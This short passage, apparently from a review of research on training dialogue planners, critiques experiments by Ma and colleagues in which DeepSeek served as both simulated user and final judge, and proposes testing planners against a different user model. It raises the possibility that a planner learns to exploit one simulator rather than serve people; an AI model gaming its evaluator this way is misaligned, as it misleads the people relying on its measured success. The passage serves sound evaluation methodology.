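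None of these methods removes the need to test a system with critics or users it was not trained on. Ma and colleagues recommend independent evaluators, different simulators and studies with people, but in their own experiments DeepSeek served as both the simulated user and the final judge. Testing each trained planner with a different model as the user would take little extra work, and a large fall in its success rate would suggest that it had learned to handle one simulator rather than people.
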